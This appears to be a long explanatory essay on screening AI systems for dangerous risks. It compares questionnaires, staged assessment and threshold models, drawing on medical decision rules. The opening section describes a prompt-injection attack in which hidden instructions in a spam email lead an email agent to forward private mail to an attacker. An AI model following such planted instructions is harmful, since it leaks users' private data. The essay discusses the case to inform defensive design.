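Danger can also come from a combination of answers that are each harmless alone. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison warned against giving an AI agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world all at once. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an agent that manages someone's email. An attacker sends a spam message containing hidden instructions, and the agent follows them, forwarding private emails from the inbox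 to the attacker. The attack fails if the agent can't read strangers' messages, can't see private data or can't send anything without approval. Meta therefore advises developers to allow an agent at most two of the three properties unless a person supervises it or there is another reliable check.

This example also shows that a short rule can deal with a combination once somebody has identified it. A fast-and-frugal tree with three questions is enough, since it clears an agent at the first "no" and flags it only after three "yes" answers. Unknown combinations are harder to screen for because ten yes-or-no cues form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and a screen's designer can't study them all. Flagging every system with any "yes" would catch these combinations, but it would also flag almost every useful agent.

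Some combinations involve many systems at once. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a failure in one such model affects all its users at the same time. Each of a company's 1,000 systems might be a minor risk on its own, but a fault in the model they share could disable hundreds of them on the same day. Fully assessing each system separately would miss this too, so someone also has to look at the whole collection.

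New threats are a problem for screening questions because nobody can learn a rule from outcomes that haven't occurred. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) contrast two campaigns that the AI developer Anthropic investigated in 2025. Early in the year, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month, with a person still heavily involved in directing the work. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group using AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations in a spying campaign. Someone who wrote a screen after the first case might have asked how much a model helps an unskilled criminal, but not how much of an attack it can run unsupervised. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles about every four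 months, which is about an eightfold increase between one annual questionnaire and the next.

A catastrophe that has never happened provides no outcomes from which to calculate a questionnaire's weights. People doing a full assessment have no past cases either, but they can work out how the harm might happen and test each step. In practice, they may not look for new kinds of risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the developers monitored two to four kinds of risk, and none scored above 10% for a commitment to search for new kinds.

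Finally, people change their answers or their designs to pass the screen. Trout and colleagues say insurance customers often answer questionnaires wrongly because they misunderstand the questions or misrepresent the facts. A manager who knows "acts without human approval" triggers an assessment can add an approval button for a clerk to click routinely. This changes the answer to "no" but barely changes the risk. If the owners of five of the 20 dangerous systems did something similar, the example screen's sensitivity would fall from 95% to about 71%. Developers can also keep a model just below a compute threshold.

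Companies sometimes change a screen's cut-off. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft safety policy before publishing the final version in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the draft thresholds in tests of cyberattack ability. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them for this reason. But gaming is the most direct reason to expect a screen to miss the worst systems in particular, since their owners often have the most to lose from a close examination.

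### What would replace the short list

Supporters of full assessment want to start from the harm and work backwards. A threat model sets out who or what could cause a severe outcome, which steps would lead to it and which abilities each step requires. Meta's safety policy does this for the takeover of a well-protected corporate network. The attacker has to get into the network, find sensitive data and move between machines. Meta links these steps to a model's ability to solve hard hacking exercises, which testers can then check. According to Stelling and colleagues, only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways of this kind.

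The next step is to quantify the risk. Jackson and colleagues object that most company thresholds are strict yes-or-no points, so a model just below the line counts as safe. They recommend using Bayesian networks instead, which are diagrams where each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one quantity affects the probability of another. Analysts set the starting probabilities from test results, past attacks and expert opinion, and update them as evidence arrives.

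A two-node example with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can write expert-quality malicious code. If it can, the chance of a serious attack in the next year is 10%, and if it can't, the chance is 1%. The overall probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%. If new tests raise the 20% to 70%, the overall probability rises to 7.3%. Multiplying the overall probability by the likely damage gives an expected loss. A threshold test would show no change if the model still fell just short of the threshold.

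A system passes a screen if nobody finds a warning sign, but a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, much as Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" where survival is at stake. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to release for a particular setting. The developer usually argues that the model can't do the harmful thing, that safeguards would stop it, or that the model is unlikely to try.

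Safety cases also show how much doubt remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to combine confidence in the parts of an argument into confidence in its conclusion, using the example of a claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. If a conclusion rests on five independent claims and the assessors are 95% confident in each, their confidence that all five hold is 0.95^5, or 77%. That would be alarmingly low for a system that could kill thousands of people. Safety cases for AI are also immature. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* finds significant limitations in those that AI alignment researchers have drawn up so far, even where the researchers borrowed from established safety engineering.

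Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to examine a developer's security, hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released. The auditors would choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's. Trout and colleagues add "chaos testing", in which testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output to see whether the error spreads to the others. This might reveal a dangerous combination that no questionnaire had listed.

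Most of this is still a proposal. The median score in Stelling and colleagues' review was 18%, and the highest was 34%. No developer published a probability or severity score for any of its risks. The reviewers scored written commitments, so actual practice may be better or worse.

### What full assessment costs and misses

The obvious objection is that there aren't enough experts. Suppose an organisation has 3,000 days of specialist time. That allows three days for each of the 1,000 systems, or nearly ten for each of the 313 that the screen flags. If a three-day examination finds a danger half the time and a ten-day examination finds it 90% of the time, examining everything would uncover about 10 of the 20 dangerous systems, while screening first would uncover about 17.

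Heavy-tailed harm changes this comparison only if the screen is bad at catching the worst system. Examining everything gives a 50% chance of finding that system. Screening first gives a chance of s × 90%, where s is the chance that the screen flags it, so screening first is better as long as s is above 56%. Supporters of full assessment can reply that s could be close to zero for a new kind of catastrophe or for a system whose owner is hiding the danger. But a rushed examination might also miss these cases.

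Trout and colleagues call questionnaires "slow, rigid, and binary", but they concede that thorough assessment is hands-on and won't scale. They suggest that insurers use automated scans instead of specialists for smaller customers, as insurers already do for cyber insurance.

Thorough assessments can also miss things, as the audit of pymetrics did. Brundage and colleagues warn that even accurate audit conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They propose attaching conditions to each finding, withdrawing it when the conditions no longer hold, and monitoring the system continuously. This would make audits more reliable but also more expensive.

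Quantified estimates have a different weakness, which is that they can be too imprecise to guide a decision. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) favour estimating likelihood and severity, but acknowledge that for rare or novel catastrophes the result may be a very broad range. If the chance of a $10 billion disaster is between one in a million and one in 1,000, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $10 million, so a $1 million audit might be well worth the money or a waste of it. Raman and colleagues recommend wide safety margins and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Critics can at least see which assumption to dispute in an explicit estimate, whereas a questionnaire's cut-off can rest on the same guess without stating it.

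Concentrating on catastrophes can also distract from ordinary harm. Jackson and colleagues, who support more detailed risk modelling, criticise developers for focusing too much on novel attacks. They think AI may shift the balance between attackers and defenders sooner by improving common techniques such as phishing.

Without limits, the argument from heavy tails would justify examining everything, since someone can imagine a disaster involving almost any system. Taleb and colleagues restrict it to harms that multiply and spread, as a pandemic does, and say that some claims of risk are frivolous. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings would rarely qualify. With that limit, full assessment looks affordable for frontier developers. Auditing the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' review at Brundage and colleagues' second level would cost $12 million or more, far less than the $104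 million it would cost to audit 1,000 uses at the price pymetrics paid. Someone still has to screen the 1,000 uses for those that could do severe harm before the specialists start work.

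## The view that a cheap screen should decide what gets full assessment

Many AI governance researchers would run a quick screen on every system and have specialists assess the ones it flags. They would use the screen only to decide which systems to examine more closely for now, and they don't think either a flag or a clearance settles whether a system is safe.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, suggest that the cruder the measure used to flag a model, the less burdensome and easier to reverse the resulting duties should be. Training compute is a crude measure, so they would have it trigger notices to the regulator, further tests and a few precautions, such as tighter security, which the developer could drop if the tests found little risk. Choosing lasting safeguards requires a better measure. For this, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds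 for frontier AI*, would use capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. Estimates of the probability and severity of harm would be better still in principle, but Koessler and colleagues consider them too unreliable to determine decisions and would use them mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts screening as a first step. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter.

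Regulators in other fields already work this way. Heim and Koessler cite the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it starts a thorough ecological risk assessment. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it poses. Bommasani and colleagues note that US banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision. Supervisors start with large banks because their failure would do more damage, not because size makes a bank unsound.

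### What experts agree on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked how widely experts share this view. In autumn 2024 the team, from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 were other AI researchers. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for some of the statements about training compute:

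| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| A company whose model exceeds a compute threshold should do further risk assessments | 0.97 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

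The experts agreed more on having stages than on what the first stage should measure. They supported using different types of threshold for different purposes (1.13), and agreed strongly that a company should examine a system further before release if its estimated risk exceeds a threshold (1.49). They were more divided on whether any threshold should use compute than on any other statement in the survey.

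Respondents also split by employer. Those outside the private sector favoured using compute to decide what gets further scrutiny (0.79), while those in the private sector were close to neutral on average (−0.17). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but they may also know more about how poorly compute predicts danger, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. Only 22% of respondents worked in the private sector, so their average rests on few people. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. A year later, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) found researchers still divided between using compute thresholds, avoiding them and using them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

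### When an assessment is worth its cost

The case for putting a screen first comes from a model that doctors use to decide when to treat. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) showed that a test is worth doing only when the probability of disease falls in a middle range. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the disease is very unlikely, treat without testing if it is very likely, and otherwise test and use the result to decide whether to treat. For AI systems, the screen corresponds to the test and full assessment to the treatment.

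Suppose a system has a probability p of causing a loss L if nobody assesses it. An assessment costs C and prevents a share e of the expected loss. Without the assessment, the expected loss is pL. With it, the organisation pays C and still faces an expected loss of p(1 − e)L. Assessment is therefore worthwhile when peL is greater than C, or

p > C/(eL)

If a full assessment costs $200,000 and would prevent half of a $1 billion loss, the threshold probability of that loss at which the assessment breaks even is 200,000/(0.5 × 1,000,000,000) = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

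This is the medical formula in different symbols. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Assessing a harmless system wastes C, so H = C. Assessing one that would have caused the loss saves a net eL − C, which is B. Substituting gives C/(eL).

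The formula gives the value of a screen. In an example with 1,000 systems, 20 are dangerous, and each of those has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion loss.

| | Chance that the system is dangerous | Chance of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Before screening | 2% | 1 in 500 |
| Flagged | 6.1% | 1 in 165 |
| Cleared | 0.15% | 1 in 6,870 |

Before screening, every system is above the threshold of 1 in 2,500, so the organisation should assess all 1,000 at a cost of $200 million. After screening, the 687 cleared systems fall below it. Not assessing them saves $137 million and gives up about $50 million of expected protection, the value of assessing the one missed system.

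With these figures, the screen helps only if between about 0.13% and 5.3% of the systems are dangerous. Below that range, even flagged systems aren't worth assessing, and above it, cleared ones are worth assessing too. Cleared systems also become worth assessing when the possible loss is large enough. At a base rate of 2%, a cleared system has a 1 in 6,870 chance of being dangerous, which justifies assessing it once the possible loss passes about $2.7 billion. Supporters of full assessment are then right, unless someone builds a more sensitive screen.

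Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. In this formula, p has to be the chance of the loss itself, not the chance that the system is dangerous. A cleared system has a 0.15% chance of being dangerous, and multiplying that by the full $1 billion would overstate the expected loss tenfold and lead to assessing every system.

The value of e depends on both the quality of the tests and whether managers act on the results. An assessment prevents nothing if managers ignore it, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update. If e were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the threshold would be 1 in 250.

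Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for how heavily the decision-maker weighs the harms of treatment against those of the disease. If a company would bear only 1% of a $1 billion loss and the public would bear the rest, the company's threshold is in effect 1 in 25 instead of 1 in 2,500. This is a reason for regulators to set the threshold themselves.

### Misses at the first stage

If the specialists see only flagged systems, they can't find a dangerous one that the screen cleared. The sensitivity of the whole process is the product of the two stages:

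total sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

If a screen catches 95% of dangerous systems and the full assessment recognises 90% of those it receives, together they catch 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%. Of 20 dangerous systems, the screen misses one and the specialists miss about two more. Better specialists might find those two, but they can't raise the share caught above 95%. If the owners of five systems gamed the screen and cut its sensitivity to 71%, as in the earlier example, the share caught would fall to 64%.

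Losses at the first stage can be much larger than this. *A Cost-Effective Two-Step Approach for Multi-Cancer Early Detection in High-Risk Populations* describes a first test that caught 49.9% of cancers. Researchers gave a second test only to people who were positive on the first, which lowered the share of cancers caught to 39.9% and the share of healthy people with a false alarm from 9.0% to 0.7%.

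False alarms behave differently from misses because the second stage can correct them. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, on testing for tropical diseases, gives the formula:

total specificity = Sp₁ + (1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂

The example screen clears 70% of harmless systems. If the specialists clear 90% of the harmless ones that reach them, the two stages together clear 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 97%, and about 29 harmless systems get a wrong verdict instead of 294. For this reason, HIV programmes usually start with a highly sensitive test and follow it with a highly specific one. An AI screen should likewise have a low cut-off, as long as the specialists can handle the extra flags.

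The product is correct only if Se₂ is the specialists' success rate on flagged systems, which may differ from their success rate in general. *Comparison of Overall Sensitivity and Specificity across Different Newborn Screening Algorithms* makes a related point about treating successive tests as dependent. If the screen and the assessment rely on the same evidence, they will tend to miss the same systems. In the extreme case, the one system that the screen misses is among the two that the specialists would have missed. The total is then 90%, and the screen has not reduced sensitivity. The same calculation applies to developers who test their models in two stages.

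### The systems that nobody checks

All of this assumes that the screen's 95% is accurate, but a screen can look far better than it is when nobody assesses the systems it clears. This problem is called verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an invented example in which 500 people have a cancer scan. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five of those have cancer. Someone who counts only the people who had biopsies finds that the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

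In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed a correction that assumes the unchecked people in each group resemble the checked ones. If 50 of the 75 checked people with abnormal scans have cancer, then about 67 of all 100 people with abnormal scans should have it. If five of the 40 checked people with normal scans have cancer, then about 50 of all 400 people with normal scans should have it. The scan therefore detected about 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%.

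The correction is simple, but it depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 normal scans had included two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found this problem in a published study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% based on 122 examinations that had turned up no missed case. One missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. A much larger study of a heart scan had found 32 missed cases, and its estimate of 65% barely changed when Cronin and Vickers added or removed a few. A good screen misses few cases, so its sensitivity is especially hard to measure.

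Medical researchers often leave negative screening results unchecked. *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* explains that giving those patients the definitive test can be costly, unacceptable or unethical. Examining an AI system that is probably harmless doesn't hurt it the way a biopsy hurts a patient, so the main obstacle is the cost.

### Auditing cleared systems

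The most direct remedy is to assess a random sample of the cleared systems. Suppose the specialists have found 19 dangerous systems among the 313 flagged ones, then audit some of the 687 cleared ones and find none. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, adjusted for a limited number of systems, some of the unaudited systems could still be dangerous. The table assumes that the assessments are accurate and cost $200,000 each, and that the organisation wants 95% confidence.

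| Cleared systems audited, none dangerous | Cost | Missed systems still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $10 million | 38 | 33% |
| 100 | $20 million | 18 | 51% |
| 300 | $60 million | 5 | 79% |
| 434 | $87 million | 2 | 90% |

An organisation would have to audit 434 of its 687 cleared systems to show that the screen catches at least 90% of the dangerous ones, which would use up nearly two-thirds of the $137 million the screen had saved. A much smaller audit could expose a bad screen. If the screen had cleared 20 dangerous systems, an audit of 100 cleared systems would find at least one of them about 96% of the time.

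Organisations that use the same questionnaire could share the cost. If ten organisations with the numbers in the example each audited 50 cleared systems and found nothing, the pooled result would put the screen's sensitivity at 83% or more, and each would still pay only $10 million. This works only if the questionnaire performs about equally well in all ten.

Which systems get audited matters as much as how many. Auditors who follow their hunches may find more dangerous systems, but they can't use the result to estimate how many remain. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the estimated share of dangerous cases among those with the same screening result is unbiased if only that result determines who gets checked, but it can be biased if other information also influences the choice. An organisation could therefore audit a random sample for measurement and let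 its specialists pick a few more systems to look for dangerous ones the screen missed, as long as it keeps the two sets of results separate.

Some medical researchers plan for such checks. In *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health*, a team screened 290 participants, then followed up all 85 classed as at risk and the first 92 of the 205 classed as low risk. Auditing the same proportion of cleared systems in the AI example would mean assessing about 308. Taking the first 92 was convenient, but a random sample would have been safer because people who enrol early may differ from those who enrol later.

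### Incident reports, discretion and revision

Incident reports can reveal misses across all the cleared systems, provided the organisation keeps each system's screening answers. After an incident, somebody can then look up whether the screen cleared the system and which question should have caught the problem. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a government reporting scheme that is mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. Regulators wouldn't have to list every possible harm in advance, so reports could cover problems that no questionnaire does.

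However, people can report a harm only after something has gone wrong, and many harms are never reported. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that compliance is low even where reporting vaccine reactions is mandatory. Some harms are also invisible to the people they affect. A rejected job applicant sees only one decision, and could not have detected the adverse impact of pymetrics' software from it. For a tail failure, a rare failure that does far more harm than usual, there may be no reports before the disaster itself.

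Regulators can use discretion to catch some misses earlier. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using criteria such as its number of users, and a scientific panel can alert the Commission to models that the thresholds miss. If experts noticed half of the dangerous systems cleared by a screen with 95% sensitivity, sensitivity would rise to 97.5%. The Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk. This spares developers of harmless models an unnecessary burden, but wrongly exempting one in 20 of the dangerous models the same screen flagged would lower its sensitivity from 95% to about 90%.

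The last remedy is to revise the cut-off on a schedule. Heim and Koessler suggest that US officials should have reviewed the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, at least every couple of months. They expect that regulators might have reason to raise a cut-off after learning that the models just above it are harmless, or to lower it if newer models became dangerous with less compute. A schedule also gives an organisation a set time to use its audit results. Without one, managers may reconsider the cut-off only when specialists have too many flagged systems to examine, which is when managers have the strongest incentive to raise it.

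### When the probability and the loss are guesses

Critics can object that nobody knows p or L for a kind of harm that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues concede most of this. They say there are few past incidents to learn from, researchers understand little about why AI systems fail, and no single party has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold intelligence on malicious actors. Companies also have a motive to estimate low. The experts in the Oxford survey shared both worries, scoring the lack of reliable estimation methods at 1.23 and the risk that companies play down the danger at 1.44.

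Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing an estimate among several people to make it harder to aim for a convenient answer. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with having the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it for use and releasing it, with none of them estimating the total. But combining the answers can multiply their errors. If all five answers are too low by a factor of two and they are multiplied together, the combined estimate will be too low by a factor of 32.

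Supporters of the staged approach can reply that a manager doesn't need an exact estimate. With a threshold of 1 in 2,500, the manager needs to know only whether the chance of a $1 billion loss is higher or lower than that. If experts disagree about whether it is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, either estimate justifies an assessment. A manager who refuses to estimate the chance and leaves the system unassessed is in effect assuming that it is below 1 in 2,500.

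The formula can't settle the matter when the plausible range includes the threshold. This is likely for novel catastrophes, for which Raman and colleagues expect very broad ranges. Other industries deal with such cases by using two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues describe the rules for British nuclear plants, under which a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These industries typically require operators between the two thresholds to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could respond to a middling estimate with a short examination, which might narrow the range enough to show whether a full one is worthwhile.

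The threshold is harder to apply when the potential loss is very large. If L is $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 1 in 2.5 million, and hardly anyone could show that a system's risk is below that. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform such decisions but not determine them. The survey's respondents were neutral on average (0.00) on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a system's release.

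## Does a short rule lose accuracy? The record in medicine

Doctors have tested short screens, which they call clinical decision rules, on far more cases than anyone has in AI governance. These are checklists that clinicians use to decide whether a patient needs a further test or treatment. One detected nearly every serious brain injury among tens of thousands of children, but another, with only three items, missed most of the patients it was meant to find.

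### How researchers make and test a rule

In the first stage, derivation, researchers record many possible warning signs in a group of patients, find out who had the disease, and use statistics to pick the few signs that best separate the sick from the well. In the second, validation, they apply the finished rule to new patients, preferably in other hospitals. In the third, an impact trial, some clinicians or hospitals, chosen at random, use the rule while others carry on as before, and the researchers compare the patients' outcomes.

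The third stage matters because an accurate rule may change nothing, as happened in the trial that led to the coronary care tree. Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, add that a rule can help patients without being more accurate, for instance by changing when doctors act. They found only 27 randomised trials, covering 14 conditions, and most had a high or unclear risk of bias. In five trials on sore throats, rules cut antibiotic prescriptions by about 14%. In three trials on children with a possible serious bacterial infection, rules did not improve care on the measures the researchers used.

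Some rules come into use without any of this evidence. In *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, a critical review, the emergency physician Morgenstern (2023) traces the RASP score, which estimates the risk of HIV from a needle injury. The only source Morgenstern could find was a 2003 paper that explains how to use the score but not where its numbers came from. An online calculator still gives doctors an exact figure. An AI questionnaire that produces a risk score can look equally precise, even if no one has checked it against outcomes.

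### The Ottawa ankle rules

*Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran* (Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani, 2006) reports that only about 15% of people who go to hospital with an injured ankle have a clinically significant fracture. Doctors still send almost all of these patients for an X-ray. Under the Ottawa rules, an ankle needs an X-ray only if the patient has pain or tenderness at certain points on the inner or outer ankle bone, or can't put weight on the foot. Any "yes" is enough, as in the cautious type of fast-and-frugal tree called a rake. Among the study's 200 patients, the rules caught all 37 ankle and midfoot fractures and correctly ruled out a fracture in 40.5% of the patients without one.

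Pooled results are mostly as good. Gomes, Chau and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa ankle rule to exclude fractures*, cite two earlier reviews that put sensitivity in adults at 97.3% and 99.4%. Their own review of 15 studies and 8,560 adults found a sensitivity of only 91% and a specificity of 25%. Three studies with sensitivities of 59%, 70% and 74% seem to account for the lower figure for sensitivity.

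Two of these three figures are weak evidence against the rules. The 70% comes from a study with only ten fractures. The 59% is based on 262 patients, which suggests it comes from the same team's earlier audit, *Adequacy of clinical information in X-ray referrals for traumatic ankle injury* (2020). That audit relied on what clinicians wrote when they requested an X-ray, so the rules could appear to miss a fracture if nobody had recorded a tender bone. Someone who judges an AI questionnaire from incomplete records could make the same mistake. The 74% is stronger evidence because it is based on 319 fractures.

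If 15% of patients have a fracture and specificity is between 25% and 37%, the rules could spare between 21% and 31% of all patients an unnecessary X-ray, but only if doctors don't X-ray the patients the rules clear. Sanders and colleagues found one randomised trial in which doctors using the rules ordered fewer X-rays, and another in which using them to sort patients on arrival did not shorten hospital visits. One of the earlier reviews cited by Gomes and colleagues found no significant change in doctors' behaviour, and suggested that easy access to X-ray machines and fear of lawsuits might explain it.

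### The PECARN rule for head injuries

A missed brain injury is more serious than a missed ankle fracture because it can kill a child. A CT scan would find the injury, but its radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. UC Davis Health's *New study validates prediction rules for pediatric intra-abdominal and traumatic brain injuries* (2024) gives an estimate of one cancer for every 500 abdominal scans in children under five. Doctors therefore want to know which children can safely go without a scan.

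The Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network (PECARN), a group of hospital emergency departments, developed one rule for children under two and another for older children. Each rule checks six signs, and a child with none of them doesn't need a scan. For older children, the signs include vomiting, loss of consciousness and a severe headache. According to *Validation of the scandinavian guidelines for initial management*, the network enrolled 43,904 children in 25 emergency departments between June 2004 and September 2006. The researchers counted a brain injury as important if the child died of it, needed brain surgery, spent more than 24 hours on a breathing tube, or stayed in hospital for several nights with damage visible on a scan.

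They first validated the rules on 8,627 of the children, and *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* gives the results. Holmes, Yen and colleagues then tested the rules on 19,999 new children in six emergency departments (*PECARN prediction rules for CT imaging of children*, 2024). The 2024 specificities below are calculated from the number of children in each age group, as reported in NICHD's *Prediction strategies may reduce inappropriate CT scans for children and youth*.

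| Validation | Children | Important injuries | Injuries caught | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, under 2 years | 2,216 | 25 | 25 | 54% |
| First, 2 years and over | 6,411 | 63 | 61 | 58% |
| 2024, under 2 years | 5,647 | 42 | 42 | 52% |
| 2024, 2 years and over | 14,352 | 170 | 168 | 42% |

The two children the rule missed in 2024 stayed in hospital for observation, and neither needed brain surgery. This is the best evidence in this field that a short list of questions can rule out a rare and severe danger.

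Showing this took a very large number of patients, because only about 1% of the children in the 2024 study had an important injury. The study included 19,999 children and 212 such cases, and even then the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity of the rule for under-twos went down to 93.1%. In a smaller validation listed in the Italian guidelines, the rules caught all 21 injuries among 1,009 children, but the interval went down to 84%, so that result could not distinguish a nearly perfect rule from one that misses one injury in six.

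The researchers could study so many children because they didn't have to scan every one. Doctors ordered scans only when they saw a need, and the definition of an important injury depended mainly on what happened to the child afterwards. A child who goes home with a serious brain injury will usually get worse within days, so checking how the children were doing later replaced many of the scans that would otherwise have been needed.

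### The HEART score for chest pain

About three-quarters of emergency patients with chest pain have no heart problem, according to *The impact of the HEART risk score in the early assessment* (Poldervaart, Reitsma and colleagues, 2013). The HEART score gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: the patient's history, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A total of 0 to 3 counts as low risk.

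Its inventors chose the five items from clinical experience and earlier research, not by statistical analysis, and weighted them equally. This is close to the equal-weights method that Dawes defended. *The Fast and the Furious* describes a first check on the records of 122 patients. It counted a heart attack, a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery, or death within six weeks as a major cardiac event. One of the 39 low-risk patients had such an event, compared with 12 of the 59 with intermediate scores and 16 of the 22 with high scores. Treating scores above 3 as positive gives a sensitivity of 97% (28 of 29) and a specificity of 42%. In a larger study, 34% of patients were low-risk, and 0.99% of those had an event.

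HEART also has evidence from trials. *Playing by the Rules* (2018) reports one in which nine hospitals switched to the score at different times. Patients did no worse than under usual care and stayed in hospital about as long, while costs tended to be lower. However, the researchers enrolled only 3,648 of the 6,600 patients they needed, so the trial could not rule out a modest increase in missed heart attacks.

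The second trial, described in *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*, tested a stricter version called the HEART Pathway on 282 patients. It added a second troponin test after three hours and replaced the doctor's impression of the history with fixed questions. Patients in the HEART Pathway group had fewer stress tests and went home sooner. In that group, 46.8% were low-risk, and none of them had a cardiac event within 30 days. If half of the 282 patients were in the HEART Pathway group, about 66 were low-risk, and by the rule of three their true event rate could still be as high as 4.5%. The trials are therefore stronger evidence that the score saves effort than that it is safe.

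Morgenstern also objects that the early research included patients whose diagnosis was obvious. If the score rules out a heart attack in a 20-year-old who bruised their chest in a fall, that counts as a success, although no doctor would have suspected a heart attack. Someone testing an AI screen could inflate its results in the same way by including hundreds of spam filters and spell checkers.

### The qSOFA score for sepsis

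Sepsis is organ failure caused by an infection, and patients need treatment quickly. The qSOFA score gives one point each for confusion or reduced alertness, a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less, and 22 or more breaths a minute. Two points are enough to flag a patient. *Prehospital qSOFA Is Associated with 30-Day Mortality Within Emergency Department Triage Strata* explains that ambulance services soon adopted the score because it needs no laboratory test.

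Researchers derived qSOFA to predict which patients with a known or suspected infection would die or need a long stay in intensive care. When they published it in 2016, nobody had tested whether it could detect sepsis. Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, describe a comparison of several scores on 221,429 ambulance records, in which qSOFA had a sensitivity of 23.1%. It did little better in the hospital study *Poor performance of quick-SOFA (qSOFA) score in predicting severe sepsis and mortality*, where it flagged 32% of patients who arrived with severe sepsis.

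NEWS2, a general early-warning score, performed best on the ambulance records, with a sensitivity of 73.1% and a specificity of 81.6%. Only 6.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, which implies that about 1.7% of all the patients did. Among 10,000 such patients, qSOFA would miss 132 of the 172 with sepsis and NEWS2 would miss 46, but NEWS2 would also raise about 1,800 false alarms.

*A comparison of qSOFA, SIRS and NEWS* suggests that qSOFA has low sensitivity because its derivation relied on critically ill patients, who differ from the people a screen has to sort, and because its cut-off is too strict. By the time a patient has two of the three signs, the disease is often advanced, so the score is better at identifying patients who are already seriously ill than at giving an early warning. An AI screen that checks only for signs of serious harm would have the same weakness.

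In 2021 the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which publishes international treatment guidelines, advised against using qSOFA as the only screening tool. In the 2026 edition, Prescott and colleagues strongly recommend that hospitals using a single tool choose any of four other scores over qSOFA.

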